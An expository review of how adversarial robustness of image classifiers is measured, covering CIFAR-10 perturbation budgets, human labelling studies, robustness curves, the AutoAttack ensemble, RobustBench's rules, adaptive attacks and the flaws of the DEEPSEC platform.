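Researchers have mostly judged the CIFAR-10 budget by looking at examples. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows sample images and describes changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a different conclusion, based on attacks against a stronger network.

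Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and then the originals, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

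The three people scored about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, which implies that they got about 64% of the 2,629 right. GPT-4 got 44% right.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an image valid if two of the four participants, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had added recognisable features of another animal or vehicle. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

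The human estimate comes close to a limit that Bartoldson and colleagues had derived separately, from how robustness improves with scale. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic images and fitted a formula for the loss L, a measure of error during testing. For a network with N weights and D training images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48 \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

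As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. This limit also depends on image quality, and with the best image generator they had, the same method gives about 84%.

The close match between the two estimates is partly luck. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted another formula to the same experiments, and its final term of 0.52 implies a limit of about 87%. The limit is also extrapolated far beyond the data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹.

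The human study has its own weaknesses. Its three participants belonged to the team that ran it, and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 images. Some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack, since the network mislabels 6.32% of unaltered test images. The attack was aimed at the network, so one designed to confuse people might lower the human score further.

Still, if 727 test images have a permitted version in which people no longer see the original class, a classifier that always agreed with people would score about 93%. A network could reach 100% only by giving the original label to pictures that people see as something else, as the certified MNIST network did. Current leaderboard scores are well below 93%, so most of the remaining errors are real. A gain from 70% to 74% is probably an improvement, but a gain from 94% to 98% might not be.

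The 8/255 budget permitted the same changes in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used it, as in 2024. It always allowed label-changing images, but attacks could fool weaker networks without finding them. A simplified example from Addepalli and colleagues, who adapted it from earlier work, shows why. Suppose an image has one strong feature, which matches the true label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

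- A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Shifting every feature by 0.06 reverses the average and makes the classifier almost always wrong. A person who looks at the strong feature sees hardly any difference.
- A classifier that uses the strong feature is right only 90% of the time. To fool it, an attacker has to change that feature by more than 1, which also changes what a person sees.

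Attacks on robust networks thus tend to produce images that also mislead people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives informal evidence of this for CIFAR-100. It describes a lecture audience who saw images attacked at 8/255, chose from a short list of classes, and agreed with the attacker's target label. The short list would have made agreement more likely.

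Whether people notice a change depends on the image. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that used 224 × 224 photographs of birds and showed participants a change of 8/255 as an example of a "highly perturbed" image.

### Budgets above 8/255

Larger budgets let attacks change the label of more images, though not every image. According to Addepalli and colleagues, some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 16/255 look unchanged, while others partly resemble another class. At 32/255, they find that attacks often change the class people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and another in which 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. They warn that defences built for 32/255 may already be too invariant.

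Contrast seems to explain much of the variation between images. In the examples that Addepalli and colleagues show, high-contrast images keep their apparent class at larger budgets than low-contrast ones do. Their *Supplementary Material* therefore uses only 4/255 as the imperceptible range for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, many of which have low contrast. They did not measure these thresholds with human participants.

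Training at a larger budget forces a network to keep the original label even on images that have started to look like something else. With Mądry and colleagues' training method, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. Addepalli and colleagues instead let the network's prediction shift partway towards the new class on strongly altered images. With a larger network, their method reached 58.04% accuracy at 8/255 and 35.31% at 16/255, compared with 56.17% and 30.87% for the strongest earlier method they tested.

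The result at 16/255 is hard to interpret. It comes from attacks that only query the network, which were chosen because they usually leave the apparent class unchanged. Under AutoAttack, which also uses gradients, the same network scored 26.57%. Some of the nine-point difference may come from images that no longer fit their original label, and some from the weakness of the query-only attacks. Separating the two would require people to label the perturbed images.

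At the extreme, an attacker can remove the object altogether. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 images altered until they look like coloured noise, which the network still gives their original labels with nearly full confidence. The changes have an ℓ2 norm of about 16, so no scenario limited to small changes would detect this failure.

### Accuracy as a curve

Even a budget that preserves every label gives only one point on a curve. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes a network mislabel image x, or zero if the network already mislabels it. Robust accuracy as a function of the budget is then

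$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

Suppose the smallest changes that fool one network on five images are 2, 9, 9, 10 and 10, in units of 1/255, and the smallest that fool another network on the same images are 1, 4, 12, 14 and 16. With a budget of 8/255, the first network scores 80% and the second 60%. With a budget of 11/255, the first scores zero and the second still scores 60%.

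*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve instead of a single point. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that rankings at one budget depend heavily on the chosen budget and norm. It recommends curves as the standard tool but notes that they take a lot of computation.

Curves cross in practice as well. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at several budgets and tested each with a twenty-step attack at a range of strengths. These are the accuracies for three of them:

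| Test budget | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | **82.67%** | 79.19% | 71.20% |
| 4/255 | 70.87% | **71.81%** | 66.20% |
| 6/255 | 56.25% | **62.91%** | 60.54% |
| 8/255 | 41.20% | 53.72% | **54.67%** |
| 12/255 | 17.54% | 35.93% | **42.09%** |

At the standard budget, the network trained at 12/255 leads the one trained at 8/255 by less than a point. A leaderboard would rank the 12/255 network first without showing that it is eight points worse at 2/255. The result also suggests that training at a somewhat larger budget than the one tested is an easy way to raise the score on a fixed test.

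An ordinary attack has to be run again for each budget to draw a curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image, and one run gives the whole curve. The changes it finds may be larger than the true minimum, so the curve is still an upper bound.

Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks into ensembles that keep the smallest change any of them finds for each image. They limited the ensembles to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A program divided these queries among the attacks by repeatedly giving more to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query. The program used 17 defences to do this, and the researchers then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other defences, using 1,000 images for each. The table gives the results for the largest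 ensemble.

| Norm | At least as strong as AutoAttack over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average difference at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points stronger |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points stronger |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points weaker |

AutoAttack thus remains slightly better at the ℓ∞ budgets where most researchers use it. The comparison over whole curves may also favour the new ensembles a little. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below those lines.

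More importantly, when Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the rankings under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under ℓ∞. To avoid choosing a budget, they rank defences by the area under the curve, as a share of the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best real one on each image. One CIFAR-10 network is third at 8/255, with 66.5% against 67.8% for the two leaders, but first by area, with 87.7% against 83.8% for the next. It must do better than the leaders at some other budgets. The same network ranks 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

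Ranking by area avoids the need to choose a budget, but it still counts perturbations large enough to change the label a person would give. The area covers every budget up to the one at which even the imaginary defence fails on every image, which is well past 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A network can therefore gain credit for keeping its answer at budgets where people would change theirs. Ending the curve where human labels begin to change would prevent this, but finding that point would require human studies at many budgets, and it probably differs from image to image.

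## The standard attack and the rules for admitting defences

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a score means little unless readers know how strong the attack was. RobustBench therefore runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on every entry and admits only networks on which AutoAttack is likely to work.

### Why the attacker knows everything

Most standard scenarios for image classifiers assume a white-box attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, under which the designer of a cipher assumes that the enemy knows the method and keeps only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues similarly allow a defence to have a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can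 find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Full knowledge also gives a tighter bound on robustness, because it usually makes the best available attack much stronger. One forward and one backward pass through a network give the gradient for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, while estimating it by changing one value at a time takes 3,073 queries. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with both kinds of attack. Accuracy was 53.10% under a query-only attack and 44.28% under the best gradient attack, so a paper that used only queries would have overstated robustness by about nine percentage points.

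Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They now discourage citing that study to support this threat model.

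### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular white-box attack and the basis of half of AutoAttack. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and changes the image in small steps to raise it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(k)},y\big)\Big)$$

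The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step size η. The function P then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but P returns it to 108. If the gradient later turns negative, the pixel can move down again, as far as 92. Many attackers start from a random point inside the permitted set instead of from the original image.

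Croce and Hein found two main reasons why PGD can overstate robustness. One is the fixed step size, which the attacker has to guess even though it strongly affects the result. In their tests the loss levelled off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so running 1,000 iterations does not necessarily make an attack strong. The other is the usual choice of loss, which can be useless against some networks.

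### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack starts with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step starts at 2ε, enough to cross a pixel's whole permitted range in one move, and the attack halves it when progress slows. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the previous check raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at that check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction abruptly.

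The first APGD run uses the cross-entropy loss. A classifier gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Cross-entropy and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y, \quad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

This loss can fail against a very confident network. If a network gives three classes scores of 10, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probability of that class is about 0.9996, which leaves a small but usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it makes the other two probabilities so small that the computer stores them as zero. The gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

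To avoid this problem, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here w is the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the scores of all classes in descending order. With scores of 10, 2 and 0, the loss is −8/10, or −0.8. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −800/1,000, which is still −0.8. If the runner-up rises from 2 to 9 in the first example, the loss rises to −0.1, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

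AutoAttack's second APGD run uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise the score of a chosen wrong class t:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac12\,(s_3+s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change because t may be the class with the third-highest score. With the old denominator, the loss would then be −1 whatever the attacker did. AutoAttack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

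Croce and Hein got lower robust accuracy from targeted attacks than from untargeted ones on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, by more than 12 points in one case, although an untargeted attack should in theory be easier because any wrong label will do. An untargeted search may head towards a wrong class that it cannot reach within the budget, while the targeted version tries several classes.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. APGD, which sets its step size automatically, reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss.

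The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, so it looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced it for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

FAB treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and computes the nearest point on it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to that point is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gap's gradient. With a gap of 0.4 and a sum of 20, the estimate is 0.02, or about 5/255. Real boundaries curve, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point. AutoAttack counts the result as a success only if the change to the input is within the budget.

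Square, the last attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve the attacker's loss, computed from the network's scores. It stops after 5,000 queries. Square is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but it still works when a network's gradients point in useless directions.

The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack in Croce and Hein's tests. It covers the networks of Mądry and colleagues and three other CIFAR-10 defences, by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

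| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al., CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon et al. | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang et al. | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
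| Mądry et al., MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Cross-entropy alone would have made the Pang network look almost fully robust, and FAB alone had no effect on the Xiao network. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Across all 49 deterministic networks, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network. The ensemble can also beat its best member, because different attacks succeed on different images. On the Xiao network, the other attacks succeeded on 194 images that Square had missed, out of 10,000 in total.

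Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same ones for all datasets and norms, so a defence's own developers cannot weaken the test by choosing a poor step size. However, this also means that nobody strengthens the attack for a difficult network. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000, so the limit of 100 reflects the computation needed for testing rather than a limit on real attackers.

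### A worked run

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. RobustBench's documentation demonstrates this on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using only the two APGD attacks to save time.

| Stage | Images attacked | Newly misclassified | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 4 | 46 (92%) |
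| APGD, cross-entropy | 46 | 19 | 27 (54%) |
| APGD, DLR | 27 | 1 | 26 (52%) |

An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images leaves 58%, or 29 images. The two APGD attacks together break three more.

DLR was run only on the images that cross-entropy had failed to break, so its one success in the last row does not show that it is the weaker loss. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the full test set for this network. Cross-entropy left accuracy at 61.74%, targeted DLR at 59.54%, and all four attacks together at 59.53%. The difference between targeted DLR alone and all four attacks is one image in 10,000.

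Running the attacks in this order saves computation without changing the final score. The cross-entropy run takes 100 iterations per image and breaks 2,795 of the 8,969 images that this network labels correctly. The targeted DLR run then skips those images, which saves up to 900 iterations on each. An image that no attack breaks goes through 1,900 iterations of the three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries.

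The gap between 52% in the demonstration and 59.53% on the full set is within the margin of sampling error, which is about 14 percentage points for 50 images.

### Which networks RobustBench admits

RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. These rules correspond closely to three ways, identified by Athalye and colleagues, that defences deprive attackers of useful gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

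Zero gradients arise, for example, when a defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Since rounding changes an image only slightly, the replacement can be a function that returns its input. Other defences need other replacements, and choosing one takes human judgement. Croce and colleagues know of no defence based solely on zero gradients that achieves competitive robustness.

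Randomness in a defence makes its score ambiguous. Suppose a network labels an altered image correctly 90% of the time. A single test has a 90% chance of counting the image as robust, but requiring ten correct answers in a row lowers that to 35%. Randomness also makes each gradient noisy. Attackers can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, but this is not always enough.

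Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences, and their changes show why it is hard to keep one fixed procedure. They averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and 20 forward passes for each Square update, and cut Square to 1,000 iterations to save time. They dropped FAB because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the attack.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most defences which randomly transform the input are not random enough to withstand even ordinary PGD. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that query-based attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles whose member networks also hide their gradients. The standard test could therefore miss a weak defence of this kind, because both its gradient attacks and its query-based attack, Square, could fail.

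A defence with an optimisation loop repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it, for instance to remove a suspected attack. To compute a gradient, the attacker has to work backwards through every round of the loop. This takes a lot of computation, and the gradients can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Croce and colleagues say that attacking such defences usually requires hand-crafted combinations of losses.

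These rules bias the leaderboard towards defences that AutoAttack can measure, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. They also exclude some methods that work, such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can provide a certificate of robustness. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, the leading entries were all variants of adversarial training. This shows that adversarial training was the best approach among admissible defences, but not necessarily among all defences. Croce and colleagues plan to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available.

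Researchers submitting a new entry must also have a public paper and give the RobustBench team the model's trained weights, so that the team can run AutoAttack independently. They can submit their own AutoAttack result instead of the weights, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified and the team may later remove it.

### The reliability flag and the best known score

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network that satisfies all three rules. The network of Xiao et al. in the table above replaces the usual activation function with k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly. The gradient exists, but it is a poor guide to the network's behaviour even a short distance away.

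Square exposed the problem when it lowered this network's robust accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. Square uses less information than those attacks, so it should not have done better. The adapted attack that later reduced the score to 7.4% was Square with 30 random starts instead of one.

AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points (20 images in 10,000) below what the gradient attacks achieved. RobustBench then flags the entry as potentially unreliable and invites further attacks. But the warning depends on Square succeeding. If all four attacks miss a defence's weakness, its score is too high and no flag appears.

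The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for "best known robust accuracy", the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. For most entries, this is almost equal to the AutoAttack figure. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench paper had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack, a difference of two images. For the Xiao network, the difference is 11.1 percentage points.

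The best known figure is the better estimate of a single network's robustness, because the lowest of several valid upper bounds is the tightest. It is less suitable for ranking networks, because one that many people have tried to break may have a lower figure than an equally robust one that nobody has tested since its first AutoAttack run.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defence under test. AutoAttack adjusts its step size to each network, but its losses and search methods stay the same. An adaptive attacker can change those too, for example by replacing a rounding step with a smooth function or targeting one weak component of a complicated defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of evaluating a defence. Researchers developed existing attacks against existing defences, so the attacks' default settings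 may fail on a new defence.

Even an evaluation that aims to be adaptive can overestimate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below what had been claimed. Almost all had already faced attacks that their developers called adaptive. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

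The successful attacks were generally simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques. The effort went into finding out why a defence might fail. The team read each paper and its code, formed hypotheses, tried an attack and revised it based on the result.

One recurring fault was a loss that did not match the attacker's goal. For example, if a network assigns 40% to the true class and 30% to each of two others, the cross-entropy loss is 0.92 and the label is still correct. If it assigns 45% to the true class and 55% to a wrong one, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is 0.80. An attack that selects the image with the higher loss would choose the failed one. Using the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score as the loss avoids this, because the difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

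Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. This also makes the attacks hard to standardise. If one team lowers a defence's accuracy to 30% and another team lowers a different defence's to 40%, the gap may reflect the attackers' skill and time as much as the defences. The work is also slow. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the defences for their 2018 study than testing them.

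The site RobustML tried to rely entirely on attacks submitted by outside researchers, but Croce and colleagues found that submissions were too infrequent to give a comprehensive picture of the field. RobustBench instead uses the same fixed test for every defence, with adaptive attacks as a supplement. This seems more practical for a leaderboard, provided that nobody treats an AutoAttack score as conclusive for a new type of defence.

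Some errors become apparent only when someone reads the code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence whose developers reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The evaluation code contained a bug that hid the gradients, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

### What went wrong with DEEPSEC

The DEEPSEC platform (Ling et al., 2019) was an earlier attempt to compare many attacks and defences under uniform conditions. Carlini (2019) argues in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that its results are misleading. Croce and colleagues cite several of the same faults when they explain how RobustBench differs.

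DEEPSEC generated adversarial images against an undefended network and then tested each defended network on those images. Ling et al. described this as a white-box test, but the attacks never used the defended network's weights or outputs. The test measured only whether attacks transfer from one network to another.

The procedure also distorted comparisons between attacks, because it tested a defence only on images that had fooled the undefended network. Against one defence, an attack called LLC succeeded on 39% of the images tested, and its stronger, iterative version, ILLC, succeeded on 16.3%. But LLC's rate was based on only 134 images and ILLC's on all 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

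Ling et al. then ranked defences by their average score over all attacks. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy under two attacks and 0% under a third, while another keeps 50% under all three. The averages are 60% and 50%, so the first defence ranks higher, although the third attack always defeats it. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had the best average in DEEPSEC. Earlier attacks had shown that NAT was less accurate than Mądry et al.'s method under every norm.

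The average also mixed different threat models. Carlini explains that a DEEPSEC score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random, with a 50% chance of ℓ∞, 45% of ℓ2 and 5% of ℓ0, and then picking a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would behave like this, and adding more ℓ2 attacks to the platform would change every defence's score without any change to the defences.

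Many of the tests fell outside the threat model a defence was built for. Mądry and colleagues designed their method for ℓ∞ changes, but DEEPSEC also tested its version of the method against ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks. Carlini argues that researchers should say when they have changed the threat model. Averaging in such tests also makes a defence built for one norm look worse than one that happens to suit the platform's mix of attacks.

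The budgets were too large as well. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual budget, and up to 0.6 in some other tests. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image a uniform grey. At 0.6, the attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to replace the image with a faint version of any other.

On MNIST, DEEPSEC (Ling et al.) reported a lower attack success rate at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the attacks were not working properly. DEEPSEC also reported 30.4% success for a single-step attack that succeeded 66% of the time on the same network when Carlini reimplemented it. Sixteen runs of DEEPSEC's own version averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs could therefore easily differ by ten points, but DEEPSEC's tables gave no margins of error.

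## What shared scenarios make comparable and what they hide

Before AutoAttack, most published robustness scores came from attacks that a defence's own developers had chosen and tuned. When researchers ran one strong attack on everyone's networks, many of these scores proved far too high. The shared test also gave later work a common scale, on which the best CIFAR-10 score rose from 44% to about 74%. But that scale measures resistance to only one kind of change at one strength. Networks that do well on it can do badly on foggy or slightly warped images. Benchmarks that combine several kinds of attack can also rank networks differently depending on how they combine the results.

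### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 networks without randomness, they measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than thirty for eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

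Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks in the main results at 8/255, 16 lost less than six points or nothing, about what one would expect from replacing an ordinary attack with a somewhat better one. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points. The table gives examples from both groups, plus one MNIST network, under the names of the defences' developers.

| Defence | Dataset | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
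| Carmon et al. | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Rice et al. | CIFAR-10 | 58% | 53.42% |
| Zhang and Xu | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Mustafa et al. | CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Chan et al. | CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| Pang et al. | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki et al. | MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% |

The ranking had been wrong too. The five highest published scores among the 25 networks ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, only one of those five networks, by Carmon et al., scored above the much older network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%. Peer review had not caught the failures. According to RobustBench's late-2020 leaderboard, the defences that fell to 0.28% and 0.26% had appeared at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference, and at ICLR.

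Randomised defences did no better. In seven of nine tests, the version of AutoAttack adapted for them gave a score more than ten points below the published one. In one case, the score fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Differences of about a point may have other causes, because some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks from released code. Several developers did not reply or could not supply a network, so defenses overall may be weaker than the published comparison suggests.

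One MNIST network allows a check on AutoAttack because the network's developers also computed a certified lower bound on its robust accuracy. The bound is 93.32%, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimates the true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The published figure of 96.38% was more than two points too high.

### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench continued this comparison. The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in October 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. It passed 70% in 2023 and reached 73.71% in 2024 with the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Progress on the leaderboard then seems to have stopped. The newest of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries for this budget that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench* dated from 2024.

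Which network ranks first depends on the accuracy column used. Bunzel names MeanSparse, by Amini et al., as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The current table from Croce and colleagues lists MeanSparse at 73.10%, second to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Another attack probably lowered the score after AutoAttack had run, since the table is meant to give the best known robust accuracy.

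The leaderboard fixes the attack, but not the training data, the size of the network or the computation used for training. A higher score can therefore come from any of these as well as from a better method. Some entries differ in only one or two of these factors, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes. In the names of the network designs below, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic design.

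| Network | Design | Extra training images | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% | – |
| Wu et al., 2020 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 56.17% | 12.1 |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.14% | 1.0 |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Wang et al., 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic | 70.69% | 4.8 |
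| Bartoldson et al., 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | Synthetic | 73.71% | 3.0 |

Wu et al. used the same design as Mądry et al. and no extra data, so better training methods account for about 12 of the 30 points. In one paper, extra photographs added almost nine points to a single design. The last two steps mix changes in data, method and size, so their gains are harder to attribute to any one of these.

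A larger network helps more when there is enough data. With extra photographs, Gowal et al. got 62.76% from a WideResNet-28-10 and 65.87% from the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Without them, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to the 70-16 added only 0.3 points, though the 34-20 is already fairly large.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier teams had made their networks too large for the amount of data. They trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, using as much computation as the record holder of early 2023, which had 267 million weights. The smaller network scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. They trained their best network on 300 million different synthetic images, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs.

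RobustBench has a column for extra data, which helps readers compare similar entries, but it does not settle what counts as extra. In 2021, Croce and colleagues marked the third-placed entry, with 64.58%, as having no extra data, although it had used a million synthetic images.

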